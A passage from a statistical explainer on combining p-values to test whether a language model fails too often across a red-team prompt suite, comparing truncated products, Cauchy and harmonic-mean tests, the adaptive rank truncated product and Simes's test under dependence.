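$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}-\ln p_{(i)}\;\le\;ka+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max(0,\,-\ln p_i-a)$$

and for uniform p-values each term in the last sum has mean e^(−a). The chance that the left-hand side reaches c is therefore at most Le^(−a)/(c − ka). This bound is smallest at a = c/k − 1, and it corresponds to the combined p-value

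$$P=e\,\frac{L}{k}\left(p_{(1)}p_{(2)}\cdots p_{(k)}\right)^{1/k}$$

With k = L, this becomes e times the geometric mean of all the p-values. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) includes this rule. For the ten smallest of 1,000, the 5% cut-off rises from 63.2 to 86.0, so the geometric mean of the kept p-values has to be about ten times smaller. If the prompts are independent and nothing is wrong, only about one suite in ten million reaches 86.0. The false alarm rate is then far below the permitted 5%, and the test loses much of its power.

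Hommel's rule does not require fixing k in advance. It takes the smallest of Rüger's L values and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, which is 7.49 for 1,000 prompts. Simes's method omits that factor and is valid under independence and some forms of positive dependence. Vovk and colleagues construct a rule that is uniformly at least as powerful as Hommel's. They also prove that no rule that treats the p-values alike and is valid under every form of dependence can give a combined p-value below that of Simes.

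This limit applies to the invented suite with ten bad prompts, in which the highest failure counts ran from 7 down to 4. Simes's method gives a p-value of 0.07, which comes from the single prompt with 7 failures. So no symmetric rule that is valid under any dependence could reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level there, although the total of the ten worst scores had a p-value of about 0.01 under independence.

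A tester who knows the families can do better by combining p-values in two steps. If different families are independent and only the dependence within them is unknown, the tester can first combine the p-values within each family by a rule that is valid under any dependence, such as doubling their mean, which Vovk and Wang list. The rank truncated product then combines the family results, with L as the number of families and k as the number kept. In the copied suite, this doubles every family's p-value, a far smaller penalty than a worst-case correction over all 1,000 prompts. But doubling the mean wouldn't suit families in which one member is much worse than the rest, because the other members' p-values raise the mean. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the size of the family would be better there.

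### Cauchy and harmonic-mean tests

Since about 2019 geneticists have widely used a different kind of test, which assumes independence in its calculation but reacts much less to dependence. The Cauchy combination test turns each p-value into a score and averages the scores:

$$T=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\tan\{(0.5-p_i)\pi\},\qquad P=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If p is uniform, each score follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same Cauchy distribution as each of them, and so does the average of identical ones. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* that the test is therefore exact in both cases. It is also exact for the copied prompts, because averaging 100 independent scores that each appear ten times gives the same result as averaging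 those 100 scores once each.

The harmonic mean p-value works in nearly the same way. It is L divided by the sum of 1/pᵢ, and its simplest version treats the result directly as a p-value. Fang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness*, compare how much weight the methods give to small values. When a p-value falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, its contribution rises from 4.6 to 13.8 in Fisher's sum and from 100 to a million in the sum of reciprocals. A few tiny p-values therefore determine the harmonic mean almost entirely, which has much the same effect as truncation without requiring a choice of k.

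The tail of the transformed scores must be neither too heavy nor too light. Suppose the chance that a transformed score exceeds x falls off like x^(−γ). Gui and colleagues prove that for n identical p-values, a test that sums the scores has a false-alarm rate n^(γ−1) times the nominal one as the level approaches zero. The two rates match for every n only when γ = 1, as in the Cauchy and harmonic-mean tests. With γ = 1.1 and 1,000 copies, false alarms would be twice as common as intended. A much smaller γ brings the test close to Bonferroni's, which is needlessly strict for copies, and as γ grows the test approaches Fisher's.

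The plain Cauchy test cannot be used on raw failure counts, because a single prompt with no failures has a p-value of exactly 1 and a score of minus infinity, which makes the whole average minus infinity. At a baseline of 1% with 100 answers per prompt, about 37% of prompts have no failures. Fang and colleagues warn of this problem with discrete data and replace every p-value above 0.99 with 0.99. Each prompt with no failures still subtracts 31.8 from the sum, and in the invented suite about 360 of them together outweigh all the bad prompts.

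Chen and colleagues cut deeper. Their truncated Cauchy test keeps only p-values below 0.5, so that every remaining score is positive:

$$T=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\tan\{(0.5-p_i)\pi\}\,I(p_i<0.5)$$

They compare T with the same Cauchy distribution as before. They also considered keeping a fixed number of the smallest p-values, as the rank truncated product does, but decided against it because the best number differs between data sets.

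Applied to the invented suite, with the other 990 prompts at their expected counts, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Combined p-value | Dependence under which it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the ten worst, simulated null draws | 0.01 | independence |
| Bonferroni | 0.07 | any |
| Hommel | 0.53 | any |
| Product of the ten smallest, worst-case bound | 0.72 | any |
| Rüger, k = 10 | 1 | any |
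| Cauchy | 1 | limited, at very small levels |
| Truncated Cauchy | 0.047 | limited, at very small levels |
| Harmonic mean | 0.045 | limited, at very small levels |

About two thirds of each of the last two statistics comes from the one prompt with 7 failures, so their values are less of a compromise than they look. That prompt alone gives 0.07 under Bonferroni, and the other nine add little. The similarity to Bonferroni extends beyond this example. Gui and colleagues prove that when every pair of test statistics is jointly normal without perfect correlation, heavy-tailed tests and Bonferroni's test end up rejecting in the same cases as the level approaches zero. They also found that heavy-tailed tests have more power at ordinary levels, mainly when many of the individual tests carry a signal.

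The Cauchy and harmonic-mean tests gain more over Bonferroni's correction when the p-values tend to be extreme together. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) points out that when the p-values are identical, Bonferroni's correction still adjusts for the number of p-values, while the other two tests do not. These two tests would therefore be better suited to a set of near-identical prompts than to a set of loosely related ones.

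### How far "arbitrary dependence" reaches

Researchers disagree, at least in their wording, about how well heavy-tailed tests limit false alarms. Chen and colleagues present the truncated Cauchy test as a method for "arbitrary correlations" with accurate error rates, but Gui and colleagues write that heavy-tailed tests can show "noticeable inflation" under arbitrary dependence at ordinary significance levels.

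Both papers assume that every pair of test statistics is jointly normal and prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the nominal one as the level goes to zero. "Arbitrary correlations" therefore means any correlation coefficients within a normal model, which excludes the t-distributed statistics described above and many other forms of dependence. Chen and colleagues also have a theorem for a growing number of tests, but it requires that number to stay below the square root of the statistic. Taken literally, this condition means that 1,000 tests would need a statistic above one million, or a combined p-value below about 0.0000003. The theorem doesn't imply that the approximation suddenly fails above that p-value, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy at the 5% level.

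The simulations do not conflict either. With 100 tests at a nominal 5%, the truncated Cauchy test of Chen and colleagues gave false alarms 7.2% of the time with no correlation, 8.3% with a correlation of 0.3 and 5.4% with a correlation of 0.9. At a nominal 0.1%, the rates were between 0.10% and 0.13%. Chen and colleagues call the excess at 5% slight. Gui and colleagues looked for strict control of the false-alarm rate and found that no heavy-tailed test achieved it at 5% with a correlation of 0.5. They give no figure for their remark about arbitrary dependence, and the tests performed well in their simulations with t-distributed statistics.

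Vovk and Wang derive the exact factor by which a tester must multiply the harmonic mean of the p-values to make it valid under any dependence. For 1,000 p-values, the factor is about 10.1. A tester who rejects whenever the raw harmonic mean is below 0.05 could therefore face a false-alarm rate of about 50% under the least favourable dependence. Applying the factor would raise the invented suite's result from 0.045 to 0.45.

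Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, as the level approaches zero, the harmonic mean is correctly calibrated however strongly the p-values depend on each other near zero. They also show that, in the same limit, the Cauchy test never exceeds its level and is often conservative. These results are compatible with Vovk and Wang's because the two analyses treat dependence differently. Chakraborty and colleagues fix the number of tests and one form of dependence, subject to a regularity condition on the tails, and then lower the level towards zero. Vovk and Wang fix the level and then look for the dependence that raises the false positive rate most, which may differ from level to level. A red-team suite has some particular dependence, so the worst case is too pessimistic for it, but the tester will normally work at 1% or 5%, where the limit may be a poor guide.

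How far the actual false-alarm rate departs from the nominal rate depends on the number of tests. Fang and colleagues simulated the harmonic-mean test with equally correlated normal statistics. With 1,000 tests and a correlation of 0.3, they found a false-alarm rate of 1.5% at a nominal 1%. With 10,000 tests, the rate was 7.2% at a nominal 5%. They call the method robust in practice up to about 1,000 tests and advise caution beyond that. They cite a result by Goeman and colleagues, in which 100,000 tests with a correlation of 0.2 gave a rate of 16.4% at a nominal 5%.

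Those simulations by Fang and colleagues used two-sided p-values, which are small when a statistic is unusually high or unusually low. A red-team test is one-sided, because only an excess of failures counts against the model, and one-sided tests fare worse. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, explains why, using a model in which one shared random factor V produces a correlation ρ between all pairs of z-scores. When V is positive, it pushes every z-score up and every one-sided p-value down. The average Cauchy score then shifts by about

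$$0.60\,\sqrt{\rho}\,(\ln L)^{3/2}\,V$$

With two-sided p-values, the upward push makes high scores more extreme and low scores less so, and the leading effect cancels.

The shift is the same at every significance level, so it matters more when the cut-off is low. At a nominal 0.01% the Cauchy cut-off is about 3,183 and a shift of a few units is negligible, which is why theorems about vanishing levels don't capture its effect. At 5% the cut-off is only 6.3. For 1,000 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the shift has a standard deviation of about 3.4, and Ota's large-sample formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 9%. In simulations with 20,000 tests and a correlation of about 0.1, the rate exceeded 15%. If the correlation is weak but fixed and the number of tests grows without limit, the false-alarm rate approaches 50%, because the sign of V alone then determines the outcome.

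Ota keeps the statistic and raises the cut-off, which would go from 6.3 to about 8.7 in the example with 1,000 prompts. In the main simulations, this held the false-alarm rate at or below about 7.5%. The correction needs the correlation ρ, which one can estimate as 1 minus the sample variance of the z-scores, because a shared factor moves the scores together and reduces their spread. But bad prompts increase that spread, so when they are present the estimate of ρ is too low and the cut-off falls back towards 6.3. This bias does not affect the false-alarm rate under the null hypothesis.

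The model also has a single factor that affects every prompt equally. A suite with many families has a factor for each, and Ota leaves open whether the correction still works. Null draws that reproduce the dependence don't require such a model, but they must come from data in which the null hypothesis holds and the families are intact.

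## Choosing k from the data

With null draws that keep prompt families intact, a tester can also choose k after seeing the scores if a program repeats the selection procedure in every draw. The adaptive rank truncated product (ARTP) works this way.

### Why no single k suits every suite

Consider two invented sets of 1,000 independent scores with uniform p-values. In the first, one p-value is 0.00001 and the other 999 lie where one would expect them by chance. In the second, no prompt stands out, but each of the 100 smallest p-values is 30% below its typical value. The RTP gives these combined p-values:

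| k | One extreme prompt | 100 slightly low p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.006 |

With k = 100, the extreme prompt adds only 4.0 to a sum whose standard deviation is 13.8, so the other 99 prompts dilute it. With k = 1, the test uses only one of the 100 low p-values and misses the diffuse failure, while a compromise of k = 10 misses both the extreme prompt and the diffuse failure.

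The suspected number of bad prompts is usually too high a value for k, because bad prompts don't reliably rank at the top. In the earlier suite with ten bad prompts, typically only about four of the ten worst scores would belong to them, and including the other six bad prompts would mean including many ordinary ones. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues report that the best k is usually lower than the number of real signals. They also warn against using the k with the smallest combined p-value to estimate that number, because that k also depends on how strong the signals are.

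### The cost of trying several values

Suppose the tester computes the RTP for k = 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 and rejects if any of the five p-values is below 0.05. With 1,000 independent prompts and nothing wrong, this happens in roughly one suite in eight. Five unrelated tests would do worse, at 23%, but these five share their most extreme terms. When k and m are both small compared with L, and k is the smaller, the correlation between the two sums is about

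$$\left(1+\tfrac12\ln\frac{m}{k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

Heard's representation of the sum by independent exponential variables gives a correlation of 0.95 between the sums for k = 5 and k = 10, and 0.68 between those for k = 10 and k = 100. Trying just two values of k and keeping the smaller p-value can nearly double the false-alarm rate if the values are far apart. With k = 1 and k = 1,000, the rate rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

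A Bonferroni correction would multiply the smallest of the five p-values by five. That is valid but too conservative, since it turns a smallest p-value of 0.01 into 0.05 when the correct adjusted value is about 0.03. The ARTP instead finds the correction by simulation.

### The ARTP algorithm

Yu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Pathway Analysis By Adaptive Combination of P-Values*, introduced the ARTP to test whether a biological pathway, a set of genes that work together, is associated with a disease or trait. Applied to a prompt suite, it has five steps:

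1. Before the run, fix a short list of candidate values of k.
2. For every candidate, compute the sum of −ln p over the k smallest p-values, first in the real data and then in each of B null draws. Call the result S_k(b), with b = 0 for the real data and b = 1, …, B for the draws.
3. For every candidate, turn each sum into a p-value by its rank among all B + 1 sums:

$$p_k(b)=\frac{\#\{b'\in\{0,\dots,B\}:S_k(b')\ge S_k(b)\}}{B+1}$$

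4. In each data set, real or simulated, take the smallest of these p-values over the candidates, M(b) = min p_k(b).
5. Rank the real minimum among all the minima. The final p-value is

$$P=\frac{\#\{b\in\{0,\dots,B\}:M(b)\le M(0)\}}{B+1}$$

In the third step, each null draw needs its own p-value for every k, which can be found by comparing its S_k with the values from the other draws, since these show how S_k varies under the null hypothesis. Reusing the draws this way avoids simulating a fresh set for each one, which would take about 100 million data sets with B = 9,999. Yu and colleagues took this shortcut from the analysis of gene-expression data.

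Here is the whole calculation for nine draws and two candidates, k = 1 and k = 10, with invented sums of a realistic size for 1,000 prompts:

| Data set | S₁ | S₁₀ | p for k = 1 | p for k = 10 | Smaller p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 8.8 | 64.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Draw 1 | 7.1 | 53.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Draw 2 | 6.6 | 51.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Draw 3 | 9.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Draw 4 | 7.4 | 57.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
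| Draw 5 | 6.9 | 55.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Draw 6 | 8.1 | 54.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Draw 7 | 7.7 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Draw 8 | 6.2 | 50.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Draw 9 | 7.9 | 56.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The real data have the largest S₁₀ of the ten data sets and the second largest S₁, so their smallest p-value is 0.1, at k = 10. Draw 3 also reaches 0.1, at k = 1. Two of the ten data sets therefore have a smallest p-value at or below 0.1, and the final p-value is 0.2. Reporting only k = 10 would have given 0.1, because draw 3 would have been compared at k = 10 instead of at its own best k.

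For the two sets of scores at the start of this section, the ARTP with candidates 1, 10 and 100 would give p-values of at most 0.03 and 0.02, so it would detect both at the 5% level. But each candidate k then has a stricter cut-off, a p-value of about 0.02 on its own, which for k = 10 means a sum of about 65.3 instead of 63.2.

### Which candidates to list

Evangelou, Rendon and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Methods for Competitive Tests of Pathway Analysis*, tried every k from 1 to the number of genes in the pathway. In a large suite this takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store a sum for every k in every draw. Heard used 100,000 draws and ran out of memory beyond 10,000 p-values on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Trying only five candidate values of k reduces the storage to five sums per draw.

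The ARTP software defaults to ten candidates for k at steps of 5%, according to its manual on RDocumentation. For 1,000 prompts these are 50, 100 and so on up to 500, so even the smallest is too large for a suite with one or ten bad prompts. The largest candidates are also nearly redundant, since the sums for k = 450 and k = 500 have a correlation above 0.99. This correlation depends mainly on the ratio of the two k values, so a list such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 covers a wider range of ratios with fewer candidates.

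In *rPCMP* (2018), Cai and Li object that the ARTP loses power because it ignores the larger p-values. Their simulations had between 100 and 500 genes, up to 30 of them related to the outcome, but they only let the ARTP choose k from 1 to 10. The loss they describe may come largely from that limit. If k = L is also allowed, the ARTP considers Fisher's method as well, which uses all the p-values.

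The original ARTP combines the results for genetic variants within each gene, then combines the gene results across a pathway. Yu and colleagues found in simulations that using genes as the units was robust and powerful. Zhang, Wheeler and colleagues (2016), in *A Powerful Procedure for Pathway-Based Meta-analysis Using Summary Statistics Identifies 43 Pathways*, summarised each gene by its one or two smallest p-values, whichever gave the stronger result after correction, before combining the genes. In a red-team suite, prompt families could take the place of genes, as in the two-step combination described earlier.

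### Why the p-value is valid under any dependence

The ARTP is a special case of a general result about simulated p-values. Let D₀ be the real set of scores and D₁, …, D_B the null draws. Suppose that under the null hypothesis these B + 1 data sets are exchangeable, so that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Let T_b be any number computed from D_b, larger when the data look worse, by a rule that treats all the data sets alike. Then

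$$P=\frac{1+\#\{b\ge 1:T_b\ge T_0\}}{B+1}\qquad\text{satisfies}\qquad \Pr(P\le\alpha)\le\alpha$$

To prove this, call a data set extreme if at most α(B + 1) of the data sets, counting itself, have a T at least as large as its own. The extreme data set with the smallest T has every other extreme data set counted towards its limit, so there can be at most α(B + 1) of them in total. Because the data sets are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being extreme, and that chance is at most α. The p-value P is at most α exactly when the real data set is extreme.

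For the ARTP, T_b is −M(b). Each M(b) depends on the other data sets through the ranks, but in the same way for every b, so the result applies. The proof does not involve the L scores inside a data set, so they can be correlated, discrete or far below the baseline, as long as the draws have the same features.

The p-value for each k need not be accurate. A tester could compute each one with the exact formula for independent prompts, even in a suite full of near-copies, and take the smallest as T. The final p-value is still valid if the program does the same in every draw. An inaccurate formula only favours some values of k over others, which affects power.

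The guarantee also holds for any number of draws. Nineteen are enough for a test at the 5% level, though using few draws makes the result noisy. If the exact p-value is 0.05, 999 draws give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.007, so two testers with the same scores could easily reach different conclusions. Zhang, Wheeler and colleagues used 100,000 draws per pathway and at least ten million where the first estimate fell below 0.0001.

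The printed formula leaves the real data set out of the count, so it can give a p-value of zero. This makes no practical difference with 100,000 draws, but with 99 draws it would produce false alarms in about 6% of suites at a nominal 5% level.

### How testers lose the guarantee

Each null draw must go through the same tuning as the real data. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2014), in *Rare Variant Association Testing by Adaptive Combination of P-values*, do this with 11 candidate p-value thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20. They create each null draw by shuffling which people count as cases and which as controls, and they let the best threshold differ between shuffles "in order to preserve the validity" of the method. If they had used the best threshold from the real data in every shuffle, they would have corrected for keeping only the small p-values but not for choosing the threshold.

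A tester who sorts the failure scores, sees a gap after the seventh and settles on k = 7 makes the same mistake. Nobody will repeat that judgement by eye for 999 draws, so the remedy is to write it down as a rule, such as "cut at the largest gap among the first 50 scores", and have the program apply it to every draw.

Extending the list of candidate k values after seeing the results is harder to notice. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues reanalysed 11 variants of a gene linked to pain sensitivity and showed how the adaptive p-value changes with the largest k allowed. With their own adaptive method, on decorrelated data, the p-value was 0.053 with a limit of 2, 0.004 with a limit of 7 and 0.042 with a limit of 8. Each is valid if the researcher fixed that limit beforehand. A researcher who picks the limit after seeing all ten p-values has used the data a second time to choose k, and the adaptive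 p-value doesn't correct for that second choice.

In the same table, the conventional ARTP's p-value varies even more, from 0.05 with a limit of 2 to 0.77 with a limit of 7. The 0.77 cannot be right if the calculation followed the algorithm. Trying seven candidates can multiply the smallest p-value by at most seven, and the RTP's p-value for k = 2 was 0.0187, so the result should be no more than 0.13.

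A tester can also go wrong by generating draws until the estimated p-value falls below 0.05. The estimate fluctuates as draws accumulate, so even if the exact p-value is 0.055, the estimate may well dip below 0.05 at some point. The plan has to specify the number of draws or a stopping rule.

The most serious mistake is to use draws that lack the dependence in the real scores. Suppose that, for the earlier suite of 100 families of ten copied prompts, the tester generates 1,000 independent scores for each draw and runs the ARTP with k = 1, 10 and 1,000 at a nominal 5%. The candidate k = 1,000 alone would cause a false alarm in about a quarter of suites. Searching over k makes this worse because it tends to pick the candidate that the missing dependence distorts most. Obtaining draws with the right dependence from a language model is a separate problem.

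### Other statistics that search for the signal

Several methods replace the ARTP's simulation with a formula or measure extremeness differently. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues propose ART-A, an adaptive version of their augmented rank truncation. It uses the gaps between successive ordered p-values. Write qᵢ for 1 − p₍ᵢ₎ and set q₀ = 1. The quantities

$$Z_i=\left(q_i/q_{i-1}\right)^{L+1-i}$$

are independent uniform numbers when the p-values are, and a small gap gives a Z_i close to 1. Applying the inverse normal distribution function to each Z_i and adding up the first k gives a normal variable for every k. The sums for j and k, with j the smaller, have a correlation of √(j/k), so software for the multivariate normal distribution can supply the correction for taking the best one. (The paper's appendix prints 1 − Z_i in the sum, which would make large p-values count as evidence.)

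ART-A therefore needs no null draws, but it assumes that the scores are independent or that their correlation matrix is known and can be used to decorrelate them. It also fails when p-values are tied, because two equal p-values in a row give Z_i = 1, which makes the normal score infinite. In the invented suite, the second and third worst prompts both have 6 failures, so ART-A cannot run on the raw counts. Randomized p-values would avoid this problem.

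Heard standardizes each sum instead of converting it to a p-value:

$$PP=\max_{k}\;\frac{S_k-\mathrm{E}(S_k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S_k)}}$$

The mean and variance are those given earlier for the sum of the k smallest, so the computer keeps only one number per draw instead of every S_k. Standard deviations are not quite comparable between values of k, because the sums for small k have longer upper tails. A sum four standard deviations above its mean has a probability of about 0.003 for k = 1 and 0.0001 for k = 100. The statistic therefore favours small k. In Heard's simulations this did little harm, and the statistic had almost the same power as a search based on simulated p-values. Heard obtains the null distribution from a million sets of independent uniform p-values, but dependent draws would work as well.

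In *TFisher Tests* (2018), Zhang, Tong and colleagues search over thresholds rather than ranks. For a threshold τ they use a "soft" version of the truncated product:

$$W_\tau=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max\left(0,\,2\ln\frac{\tau}{p_i}\right)$$

A p-value just below τ now adds almost nothing, whereas in the TPM it adds at least −ln τ. For τ = 0.01 and 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of W_τ/2 is 4.5, compared with 17.9 for the TPM's sum and 4.4 for the RTP's with k = 10. Their omnibus test takes the smallest p-value over a grid of thresholds and corrects for the search with a multivariate normal approximation, assuming independence. They found the approximation accurate and slightly conservative on a grid from 0.1 to 1. A red-team suite with few bad prompts needs much smaller thresholds. At τ = 0.001, only about one of 1,000 p-values is expected to contribute if nothing is wrong, so a normal approximation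 can't be trusted.

In theory, whether searching for k is worthwhile depends on how many tests carry a signal. As the number of tests n grows, the smallest p-value alone is the best choice if fewer than about n^(1/4) tests carry a signal, but may not be if the number is between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2). For 1,000 prompts, those limits are about 6 and 32 bad prompts, but they are only rough guides because the theory is for large samples.

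Higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, counts p-values instead of multiplying them. It takes each ordered p-value in turn as a cut-off and compares the number of p-values up to that point with the number expected:

$$HC=\max_i\;\frac{i-Lp_{(i)}}{\sqrt{Lp_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

The Berk–Jones statistic makes the same comparison with a likelihood ratio. Heard describes a modified form, which is the largest value of i ln(i/(Lp₍ᵢ₎)) − i + Lp₍ᵢ₎ over cut-offs in the smaller half of the p-values where the count i exceeds its expected value Lp₍ᵢ₎.

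The difference matters most for the smallest p-values. Suppose the smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.00001, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. The higher criticism score is 9.9 and the Berk–Jones score is 3.6. Now suppose ten p-values are at or below 0.003, when three are expected. This is rarer, at about 0.1%, but the higher criticism score falls to 4.0 while the Berk–Jones score rises to 5.0. Donoho and Jin later recommended skipping cut-offs at or below 1/L for this reason.

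Both statistics depend only on how many p-values fall below a cut-off, so they sometimes stay the same when the worst prompt gets even worse. To show higher criticism outperforming the partial products, Heard had to construct an unusual case in which all the real signals have nearly the same moderate p-value. The p-values of bad prompts in a suite are likely to vary more.

| Method | What it searches over | What it makes as extreme as possible | Assumption behind the published null distribution |
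|---|---|---|---|
| ARTP | listed values of k | p-value of the product | exchangeable draws |
| ART-A | all k up to a limit | normal sum of gap scores | independence, or known normal correlation |
| Standardized partial product | all k | standard deviations above the mean | independence |
| TFisher omnibus | listed thresholds | p-value of the soft-threshold sum | independence, normal approximation |
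| Higher criticism, Berk–Jones | cut-offs at the observed p-values | excess number of small p-values | independence |

The last column matters less when the draws are exchangeable, because any of these statistics can then serve as T and give a p-value that is valid under the dependence in the suite. The choice among them therefore depends on power and convenience.

### Choosing k on a separate half of the prompts

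A tester without enough null draws to search over k can split the suite at random, choose k on one half and run a fixed-k test on the other. If the halves are independent, the test needs no correction for the choice of k. Each template family must stay within one half, because splitting it would make the halves dependent. The fixed-k test must still account for dependence among the scores in its half.

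Splitting the prompts weakens the test when bad prompts are rare. If only one prompt is bad, it has a 50% chance of falling in the half used to choose k, where the test cannot detect it. With ten bad prompts, three or fewer fall in the test half in about one split in six. Different splits also give different answers, and a tester who tries several and reports the best has made another uncorrected selection.

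Testers of language models can cheaply collect new data on the same units, an option geneticists rarely have. They can use the first run to pick the ten worst prompts by any method, including by eye, and then sample 1,000 fresh answers to each. If the model and the judge stay the same, the fresh answers are independent of the selection, so an ordinary binomial test on all 10,000 is valid with no correction for k or for the other 990 prompts. At a baseline of 1%, the expected number of failures is 100. In the invented suite, where about four of the ten worst prompts are really bad, the fresh answers would include about 220 failures. The extra sampling is a tenth of the original run, but the test covers only the ten selected prompts and would miss any excess spread thinly over the rest.

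## Error rates and power in simulations and genetic data

The guarantees described so far hold only if the null draws, or the formula that replaces them, match the data. Geneticists have measured how often the RTP and the ARTP reject when there is no effect, and how often they detect real effects. Most of the false-alarm rates are close to the stated level once the null distribution includes the dependence between tests, but in one study they are about twice that level. Several published power comparisons also fail a simple check.

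### False-alarm rates near the stated level

Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues simulated 100,000 data sets in which every null hypothesis was true, for 100, 200 or 500 tests and a k of 10 or 100. With 500 independent tests, k = 10 and a stated level of 5%, the RTP rejected in 5.15% of data sets and the ARTP in 5.04%. The standard error of such a rate is about 0.07 percentage points, so both are close to the 5% expected from a correct test. At 0.5%, the strictest level in the study, the RTP's rates ranged from 0.44% to 0.54%.

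They then gave the tests an average absolute correlation of about 0.46. They accounted for it either by resampling, which keeps the correlation in the null draws, or by transforming the p-values to independence before combining them. Error rates at the 5% level stayed between 4.9% and 5.5%. The 5.5% rate is too high to be due to chance alone, but the excess would rarely matter in practice. It is unclear which setting produced that rate, because the paper lists the same six rates for both 100 tests with k = 100 and 200 tests with k = 10.

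Ignoring the correlation raises the false alarm rate far more. Zaykin and colleagues simulated 25 tests in which neighbouring p-values had correlations between 0.47 and 0.78. When they applied the independence formula, the TPM with a threshold of 0.05 gave false alarms 10.0% of the time and Fisher's method 15.5%. After they removed the correlation, the rates fell to 4.6% and 4.8%.

All these simulations use normally distributed test statistics whose correlation the researchers know or can reproduce, conditions that red-team scores rarely meet. The simulations also cover no more than 500 tests and no significance level stricter than 0.5%. In the suite of copied prompts, ignoring dependence distorted the results most at the strictest levels, so good performance at 5% is weak evidence of good performance at much stricter levels.

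Larger simulations exist for other statistics. *ADELLE*, which presents a method for finding genetic variants that influence the activity of many genes at once, combines 10,000 tests and uses 20 million simulated data sets to examine significance levels down to 0.00025%. In an earlier version of *ADELLE*, all the methods compared held a 1% level when simulation supplied the null distribution. This is encouraging for simulated null distributions in general, but ADELLE is not an RTP.

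### A study with rates near 10%

Cai and Li's results look quite different. Their simulated data sets covered 100 people, with a correlation between neighbouring genes of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and they obtained each combined p-value from 1,000 permutations. They compared their own method with Fisher's, the TPM, the ARTP and a method that groups p-values by size. At a stated false-alarm rate of 5%, all 100 rates in their table lie between 7.7% and 14.6%, and those for the ARTP average 9.8%.

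Each rate comes from 1,000 simulated data sets, so its standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points if the true rate were 5%. Even the lowest rate is almost four standard errors above 5%. The excess occurs even when the genes are independent, with rates from 7.7% to 11.6%. These rates also conflict with the theorem that limits the false-alarm rate of a permutation test when the data sets are exchangeable. Cai and Li describe the rates as "very small" and do not discuss the excess.

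The excess also affects their power results, because a test that rejects 10% of true null hypotheses detects more real effects than one that rejects 5%. Their method's advantage over the ARTP is small in any case. With 300 independent genes, its average power was 61.7%, compared with 61.2% for the ARTP, and with 100 genes the ARTP was slightly ahead. Anyone who writes a program for the ARTP should run it on a few thousand data sets with no real effects before trusting its p-values, a check that would have exposed an error of this size.

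### Power, and when Simes's test does better

A useful rival to the RTP is Simes's test, which needs no choice of k and can reject because of a single extreme p-value. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 independent tests, of which 25, 50 or 100 had a real effect. The ARTP tried every k up to the limit shown:

| Real effects among 1,000 tests | RTP, k = 10 | ARTP, k up to 10 | RTP, k = 50 | ARTP, k up to 50 | Simes |
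|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 20% | 29% | 25% | 14% |
| 50 | 48% | 40% | 65% | 55% | 23% |
| 100 | 83% | 75% | 97% | 93% | 38% |

Searching for k lowers power by up to ten percentage points compared with fixing k at the search limit. Fixing k at a poor value can lower power by more. For example, with 50 real effects, the ARTP with a search limit of 50 detects them more often than the RTP with k fixed at 10.

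The caption gives the effect as a shift of 1.4 standard deviations in each affected test, while the text gives 0.5. With 25 real effects, the Bonferroni correction, whose power is close to that of Simes's test here, has 14% power for a shift of 1.4 and 5% for a shift of 0.5, so the caption must be right. This setting has many weak effects, whereas a red-team suite may contain only ten prompts with a shift of about 3. A prompt has that shift if it fails 4% of the time against a baseline of 1%, with 100 answers.

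In another simulation, all 500 tests had a shift of 0.5. The RTP had 54% power with k = 10 and 94% with k = 100, compared with 17% for Simes's test. These figures are for two-sided tests, so they understate the power a red-teamer could get from one-sided tests when the effects all point the same way. With 100 tests in the same simulation, Fisher's method had 49% power, but it would exceed 99% on one-sided p-values.

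Zaykin and colleagues looked at fewer real effects. In their simulations with 25 tests, each false null hypothesis had a 50% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, and with 25,000 tests a 70% chance. The TPM's threshold was 0.05 throughout:

| Number of tests | False null hypotheses | Simes | TPM | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 17.7% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| 25 | 2 | 22.4% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
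| 25 | 6 | 53.8% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| 25,000 | 50 | 36.1% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| 25,000 | 100 | 57.6% | 85.3% | 74.1% |

Simes's test has the highest power only when a single null hypothesis is false, and even that advantage is doubtful, because a direct calculation gives a power of about 15%, which would only match the TPM. It is still more powerful than Fisher's method when 50 of 25,000 hypotheses are false. Simes's test has a clearer advantage in the earlier version of *ADELLE*, where it was the most powerful method when a variant affected only about ten of 10,000 traits. With 20 or more affected traits, the ADELLE method was better.

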